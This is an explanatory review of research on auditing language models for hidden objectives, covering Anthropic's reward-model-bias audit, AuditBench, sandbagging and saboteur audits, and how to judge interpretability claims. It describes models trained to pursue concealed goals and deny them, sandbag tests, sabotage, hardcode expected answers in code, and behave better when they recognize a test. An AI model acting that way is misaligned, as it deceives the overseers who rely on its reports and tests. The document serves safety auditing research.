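Marks and colleagues (2025), at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their target was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective of giving answers that reward models score highly, whether or not those answers help the user. Reward models rate a language model's answers during training. A model could also develop such an objective without anyone planting it, as a proxy goal, because high scores and good answers usually coincide in training.

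*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the behavior was planted. The researchers first trained the model on text that included synthetic documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 biases that it claimed all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal doing so.

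The documents gave the 47 habits a common explanation. For example, the model puts chocolate in every recipe because it has learned that reward models favor it. The full answer includes this reason, so an auditor who reports only the habit has found a symptom.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams audited the model and three found the objective. This result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate or compare tools, and people who already know the answer can't repeat the audit.

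### AI agents repeat the audit

Anthropic therefore gave the same task to AI agents, language models that use tools over many steps without a person directing each step. An agent can start each attempt with no information from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often got stuck on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

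If ten agents worked independently and each had a 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one would find it about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognize the correct report among the wrong ones.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. The researchers warn that the success rates may not be representative because they also used this audit to develop the agent.

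The interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder that breaks activations into features, may also have depended on the training data more than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. They worry that the successful autoencoder was essentially a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

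### Reading the motive from activations

To test whether the model's internals could reveal the objective without this help, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) only on generic text.

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations h from one token at one layer and writes a few short passages about them. The reconstructor sees only those passages and tries to recover h. Training minimizes

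average of |h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))|²

so the text has to carry information about the activations. If the model is about to add chocolate to a recipe, for example, text that mentions chocolate should allow a better reconstruction than text that mentions only cooking. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both parts on ordinary summaries.

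They then gave the tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the 2025 paper. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. (The 13% from 2025 isn't comparable, because those agents could search the training data and used a different model.)

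In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and read that the addition was an example of known reward-model biases. The NLA gave the agents information they rarely got from conversation. It helped them find the motive connecting the habits, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The agents' other results depended heavily on which training data they could search. With only the data from the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. With the data from all stages, they did worse because they assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA did help in that case, but the sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition.

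Two features of the test limit what can be concluded from the NLA's success. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had some information about the invented documents even though its own training text left them out. The grading also favored a particular kind of answer. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and a report won only if it established that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers had added a clause to the 2025 rubric to credit evidence from internals, which they thought the old version undervalued. They had checked the result against 22 reports they graded by hand.

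A proxy goal that arises on its own might not be described in training documents like those. For example, nobody trained the CoinRun agent on papers about agents that move right, so its network had no such description for a tool to find.

An auditor also has to judge how far to trust the NLA's text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether NLA explanations help to pick out the true account of an activation. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account was chosen in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it was chosen only 56% to 64% of the time, not much better than guessing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that longer training can lower scores on some auditing tasks after an initial improvement,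 although other changes to the method reduced false claims.

### AuditBench

The Haiku model had one hidden objective, planted by one method, so results on it may not apply to other models. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to provide more variety. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviors among them. One model flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, a third subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a fourth gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

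The researchers planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways, by training models on example conversations that showed the behavior or on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The weaker method used only examples in which the model didn't admit the behavior, while the stronger also penalized examples in which it did. Combining each planting method with each concealment method produced 56 models.

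The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was instructed to identify the planted behavior. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools, or 896 attempts per set. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because some of the ten guesses could be right by luck, but every set of tools got the same number of guesses.

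There were 13 sets of tools. In the simplest, the agent could only chat with the model and write its system prompt. The others each added one tool. Three of these tools made the model produce text in an unusual way: prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion gives the model plain text without any chat format. The researchers tested each of these three in a basic version and in an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

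| Tool added to chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, basic versions | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

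The other tools that used internals were a sparse autoencoder, a second way of changing activations, and two more methods of translating activations into words. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the weaker concealment, adding one of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but left it at about 34% on models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment, these tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The best tools that didn't use internals did better even on the models where these tools helped.

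Assisted text completion reached 87% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment and 83% on those with the stronger. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behavior may reproduce one when asked to continue plain text, which is similar to how Microsoft's scanner recovers triggers. The hardest models were those trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. The average success rate on these was 22%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. They are probably the better guide to finding a proxy goal, since the training data needn't contain a written description of a goal that arises from rewarded behavior.

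Results varied widely by model. On a model that criticizes AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with plain chat. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because it pointed the agent toward features related to AI governance. However, the agent reached 15 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion. This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. On the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that used internals helped. With assisted user sampling, two versions of this model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

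Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model inserts the expected answers into its code when it can't solve a programming problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but agents asked the model generic coding questions and didn't check for that kind of cheating. Some tools misled agents. When the researchers changed a model's activations to make it more honest, its responses often described faults it didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

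AuditBench and the NLA study seem to reach different conclusions about whether examining a model's internals works better than talking to it. This may be partly because they required different answers. In AuditBench, auditors had to identify the behavior itself, which they will often see if they prompt the model in enough ways. In the hidden-objective audit, agents had to explain why the model had dozens of odd habits, and its ordinary answers didn't contain the reason.

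### Secrets of a known kind

How researchers train a target can also make its internals look more useful than they are. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an auditor had to discover a secret that a model used but denied knowing. The secret was a word the model gave hints about, an encoded instruction in its prompt, or the user's gender. The auditor knew which of these kinds to look for, so the task was easier than naming an unknown behavior.

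When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read the model's internals also helped in these two cases, but less. No method worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret.

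In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This constantly biased the models' activations toward their secrets and made tools that read internals "unrealistically effective". The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated examples. An auditing game that skips this step could give the false impression that such tools work well in general.

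### When some models may be clean

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, and the agent auditing it knew that there was one to find. With no clean models in the set, an agent could not raise a false alarm about one, and including nine wrong guesses with the right one did not lower its score. An agent could also lose credit for correctly reporting a flaw that the original Llama model already had, since Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove those flaws.

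Other tests have included clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests, but didn't know which models did this or on which tests. To win, they had to assign at least 90% confidence to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to any clean one, and support each accusation with understandable evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize the result as showing that talking to the models without access to their internals wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging ones.

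*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful case. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two benign ones. This task was much easier than the hidden-objective audit, though, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

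False alarms can be common even when an auditor finds the planted flaws. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in 32 models that make predictions about patients. A language model that could see only their predictions found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but it also reported many other problems that did not hold up when checked against the models. These clinical models are far simpler than a chat model, so the high detection rate may not carry over, but auditors of chat models also have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms.

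### Checking a guess by fine-tuning

An auditor who already suspects a behavior can test the suspicion by training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should learn a behavior more easily if it already has it in some hidden form. They train the suspect on blatant examples of the behavior but allow only a small random share p of the trainable weights to change. They then calculate

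R = score after training a share p of the weights / score after training all of them

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behavior. If training all the weights brings the score to 50 and training 5% of them brings it to 32, R is 0.64.

That was the value for Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody planted this behavior, and an earlier search had needed many prompts to find it. R was 0.00 for two behaviors that the same search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

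The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen model they came from. The training examples didn't have to match the planted behavior exactly. For a model that criticizes AI regulation, the researchers used examples that dismissed safety checks and urged the rapid release of new AI models. So a roughly correct guess can be enough, but an auditor still has to make one. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. In their own set of five planted behaviors, comparing training examples failed for one, laziness, which was hard to train into every model.

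### Behaviors that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used natural behaviors to test tools that read a model's internals. An automated system searched a model's answers for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompt to see what caused it. In one case, a model made a coding error because some parameters had misleading names. This explanation predicts that renaming the parameters would make the error rarer, which the researchers could check by sampling 30 new answers.

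A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the original conversation, the behavior and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. The task was to explain a known behavior, which is easier than naming an unknown one. Some predictors could also take five readings of the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Karvonen and colleagues picked these three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with planted behaviors.

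None of the tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, across two target models and three families of predictor. Their output usually described both the behavior and the relevant feature of the prompt, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but almost never included that the feature caused the behavior. In the coding example, the NLA's output helped the predictor recognize that the parameter names were responsible, but in other cases the tools missed the cause or identified the wrong one.

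The researchers note that most of these behaviors were simpler than those that concern auditors, such as writing code to fool a grader, and that more sophisticated behavior may be easier to recognize in activations. Their test also included only behaviors whose cause they could confirm by editing the prompt, whereas auditors often examine internals because they have no such check.

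## What the scores say about interpretability, and how to judge a new claim

Researchers can conclude from these results that interpretability tools work poorly, that they are improving quickly, or that the scores reveal little about them. Casper led both the 2023 photograph benchmark and the 2024 competition that followed it, and the two reports provide much of the evidence for the first two conclusions.

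### The case for pessimism

Interpretability tools are supposed to help show how a network handles inputs that nobody thought to include in a test set. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that these tools had rarely found a previously unknown bug, and they add on the benchmark's website that few had proved competitive in practical applications.

The benchmark gave little reason to revise that judgment. Even with images from all nine tools, people picked the right trigger from eight options only 49% of the time. Some of those answers were probably lucky. If k is the share of people who recognized the trigger, and everyone else guessed at random, then

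k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k = 0.42. An auditor with a real network has no list of options and may not know whether there is anything to find.

A skeptic will also ask what a tool adds to simpler methods, and won't give it extra credit for using a network's internals. For a tool that analyzes the user's own photographs, the simpler method is for a person to look at how the network handles them. Casper and colleagues think the person may do as well or better.

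The researchers are cautious about the low scores on their benchmark, which come from 12 trojans and one survey format. They write that it isn't clear how much failing the benchmark counts against a tool. But if planted trojans are easier to find than real bugs, as they suspect, failing to find them counts more against a tool.

### The case for optimism

The optimistic view is based on how fast solvers improved. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge opened on July 19, according to the challenge page. On October 27, 100 days later, an organizer announced on the challenge forum that many teams had beaten state-of-the-art baselines.

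The contest between attackers and detectors also gives reason for optimism. Mazeika and colleagues report that the best of the three detectors they supplied had an AUROC of 94.1% against ordinary trojans. The NJUST team trained trojans that lowered this to 52.6%, close to guessing. But two teams' new detectors scored 100% in the final round, on networks made with NJUST's method. The weights had contained a clear trace of the trojans, so one detector's failure is weak evidence that no trace exists.

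The best evidence for naming is that two entrants in the 2024 photograph competition identified all four secret triggers. In their report, Casper and colleagues call the results encouraging evidence that tools for vision models may be practical and competitive at finding combinations of realistic objects that make a network fail. No entry was best in every respect, which they also welcome because it suggests that users could combine the methods. But they say it is challenging to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

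### The case that the scores reveal little

Most of the winning methods didn't require anyone to understand a network. Exness used weight statistics, the best text teams used gradients to search for strings, and the top two entries in the SaTML string competition compared embeddings. Cod, which came third in that competition, used a genetic algorithm. It kept the five best strings so far, cut them up and joined the pieces, swapped tokens between them, and refined the results with gradients. A person could do all this without learning what makes the model refuse a request.

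The scoring didn't require more than that either. Most of the competitions gave teams no way to submit a description of what a trojan did, even if they had worked it out exactly.

Rando and colleagues report that organizing a security competition takes a lot of work for little return, and that it remains unclear whether the findings do much to advance frontier research. The lack of purely mechanistic entries in their competition is weak evidence against mechanistic methods, because specialists in mechanistic interpretability may not have entered. The competition had 12 valid entries and $7,000 in prizes, and two of the three winning teams couldn't have taken part without a grant for computing time.

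This argument is convincing for the 2022 challenge and the string competition, but less so for the photograph competition. There, the secret-trigger task scored entrants on naming the trigger, and the winning guesses came from methods designed to show people what a network responds to.

### What counts as interpretability

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Casper and colleagues judge a tool by whether it helps a person find out what a network does, and several of their best tools came from research on fooling networks. Rando and colleagues were looking specifically for mechanistic interpretability. The competitions include some successes by the broad definition but almost none by the narrow one.

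Some mechanistic researchers have since stopped defending the narrow definition. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work on whatever problems its skills suited best. The team concedes that this goes beyond mechanistic interpretability and considers the label unimportant.

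Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model recognized when it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test, subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, and called the difference v. They then ran the tests with altered activations

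a′ = a − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The measured rate rose to about 8%. Nobody had to trace a mechanism. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, says that ambitious reverse engineering was no use for this problem.

But the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, and Nanda considers that important. His team worked on sparse autoencoders for most of 2024 and found them good at suggesting unexpected explanations. Simpler methods did better when researchers already knew the concept and only wanted to detect or change it.

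That could make the competitions a poor test of such tools, because most disclosed the output and left solvers a narrow search. But AuditBench disclosed much less, and the tools that did best there still prompted the model in unusual ways instead of reading its internals.

The word "interpretability" covers two separate claims. The first is that a network's internals contain usable information about a hidden behavior, which the detection scores established for small classifiers. The second is that a person can use the internals to state what the behavior is. The secret triggers are much better evidence about the second claim than any AUROC.

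### Whether a planted flaw is a fair stand-in

Researchers often call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should reliably show the planted behavior, remain about as capable as the original, and produce text and activations that look natural on ordinary prompts. Researchers have often checked only the first of these conditions. By the paper's count, the 2025 hidden-objective audit reported only one of the five measures the paper considers, which was how often the model showed the planted behavior.

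Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much it matters how a behavior is planted. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian dishes when food comes up, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

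Some methods added the quirk to a finished model, as most earlier work had done. The most realistic method repeated the stage of the model's original training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, but altered some of the data to favor the quirk. The researchers also copied quirks by training a clean model on a quirky model's answers. They then tried to identify each quirk by questioning an activation oracle about the model's activations.

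| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, as part of the original answer-pair stage | 10.8% |
| Copied from a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Copied from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a model trained on answer pairs | 5.6% |

A researcher who used only one of these methods could have concluded that activation oracles work fairly well or that they hardly work, depending on the method. There was also no reliable way to make the test harder. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated training data lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of the methods sometimes changed with the quirk, the base model or the tool.

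This weakens both the pessimistic and the optimistic arguments, since a score on one planted flaw may reflect the method used to plant it. The low figures are more worrying because they include results for the method that most resembles ordinary training. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and all three quirks were harmless, so larger models with more serious flaws may give different results.

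### Whether old results apply to new tools

Competitors from 2022 to 2024 did not have activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, and they worked on models that are small by current standards. DeepMind's team argues that more capable models let researchers study new questions, such as whether a model detects that it is being tested. A low score for a 2023 tool therefore does not set an upper limit on what a 2026 tool can do.

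Other findings came from the tasks rather than the tools and are likely to last. Unintended triggers, for example, will mislead any method that judges a string only by the output it produces. The reliance on reference models has also lasted. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing a model with a related one, and they point out that many frontier models have no natural counterpart to compare with.

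DeepMind's team also found that a better score on a convenient measure can mean very little. For much of 2024 it tried to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately, but it couldn't tell what a given improvement would allow anyone to do. It learned more from practical tasks, which showed, for example, that its expectation that a classifier built on the autoencoder's features would hold up better on unfamiliar data was mostly false. The team now judges any test by whether success would convince it that it had come closer to its real goal. If the goal is to name behaviors, detecting trojans from weight statistics would not meet that standard.

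One commenter on the post objects that this way of thinking discourages fundamental science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their work would be good for. That may be a good reason to fund research with no obvious use, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a tool has identified a behavior.

### Five checks on a claim

Suppose somebody claims that a tool revealed an unknown behavior in a model. The following checks require only a description of the test.

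1. List what the solver knew. Write out the full answer as a sentence, then cross out every part that the solver already had. The list should include any solved examples, the knowledge that there was something to find, and anything the solver may have read about the model.

2. Look for a reference model. If the method subtracted a clean model's weights or activations, ask how well it works without them, and whether the people who are supposed to use the tool will have a clean model.

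3. Work out what a solver who never opened the model would score. In the 2023 text challenge, random sentences already matched the planted triggers about as well as the winning entry did. AuditBench allowed ten guesses per model and had 14 behaviors, spread evenly over its models. Anyone who had read the list and named ten different behaviors every time would score 10/14, or 71%. A solver who can talk to the model but not look inside it is a tougher comparison, and usually the more useful one.

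4. Ask whether the score rewards the planted cause or any input that works. To find out, imagine an answer that produces the right output but has nothing to do with what the organizers planted. It could win the SaTML string competition outright, and it would earn half marks in the 2023 challenge.

5. Ask whether the solver fixed the name before seeing the answer. If a tool gives 20 descriptions of a model, and each has a 3% chance of seeming to fit, at least one will seem to fit 46% of the time. Choosing the best layer, setting or run afterward has the same effect. Szablewski and colleagues use a good safeguard against generous judging, which is to score the tool's output for one model against the quirk of another. If the cake model's output also passes as a description of the submarine quirk, the judge is too lenient.

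### Applying the checks to activation oracles

The 41.1% for activation oracles is a good figure to try this on because Szablewski and colleagues describe their test in enough detail. As a claim, the figure would mean that an oracle lets an investigator who doesn't know a model's quirk identify it about two times in five.

The investigator, itself a language model, had much less help than most competitors. It didn't know what the quirk was, and the activations came from prompts unrelated to the quirk. However, every model included in the 41.1% figure had a quirk, so the figure doesn't measure how often the method would report a quirk in a model without one.

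For their main results, the researchers compared each quirky model's activations with those of a reference model, the one it came from. Results were generally worse without this comparison, so the 41.1% figure applies only to an auditor who has the original model.

To test a solver without access to model internals, the researchers had an investigator guess each model's quirk from samples of its answers. It almost always failed, though it did better on some of the submarine models, which the researchers left out of the main results. This comparison was easy to beat, so it may overstate how much the oracle contributed. The answers came from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and on such prompts the models showed it only 0.14% of the time. Somebody who read 100 of these answers would have a 13% chance of seeing the quirk at least once. The study didn't test an auditor who could choose the questions.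 A real auditor would ask about many subjects, and if half of a model's answers about the military mentioned submarines, five questions on that subject would produce at least one mention 97% of the time.

A separate language model that knew the quirk graded the investigator's answers, so finding an accidental weakness would get no credit, unlike in the string competitions. But an investigator might still succeed by naming the subject of the training data. If the oracle detects that a model has recently trained on a lot of text about submarines, "it brings up submarines" is an easy guess. The researchers scored answers against the wrong quirk as a check, but that can't rule this out. A better control would be a model trained on the same subject with normal answers, like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used. The results for copied quirks give some reason to suspect this problem. Copying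 lowered the average from 41.1% to 16.3%, and the researchers suggest that the directly trained models were easier partly because their training data had an unnatural style, which a copy doesn't inherit.

The investigator committed to an answer before the judge compared it with the quirk. Two of the study's other tools, which translate activations into lists of words, had no such step and were scored by checking directly for words related to the known quirk. Even for the oracle, the reported accuracy is for whichever of two layers worked better, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which layer that is.

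The evidence shows only that an activation oracle can often provide enough information to name a quirk without triggering it if the auditor has the original model and somebody added the quirk afterward in one of the usual ways. For a quirk learned during the answer-pair stage of a model's original training, the better estimate of the success rate is 10.8%.
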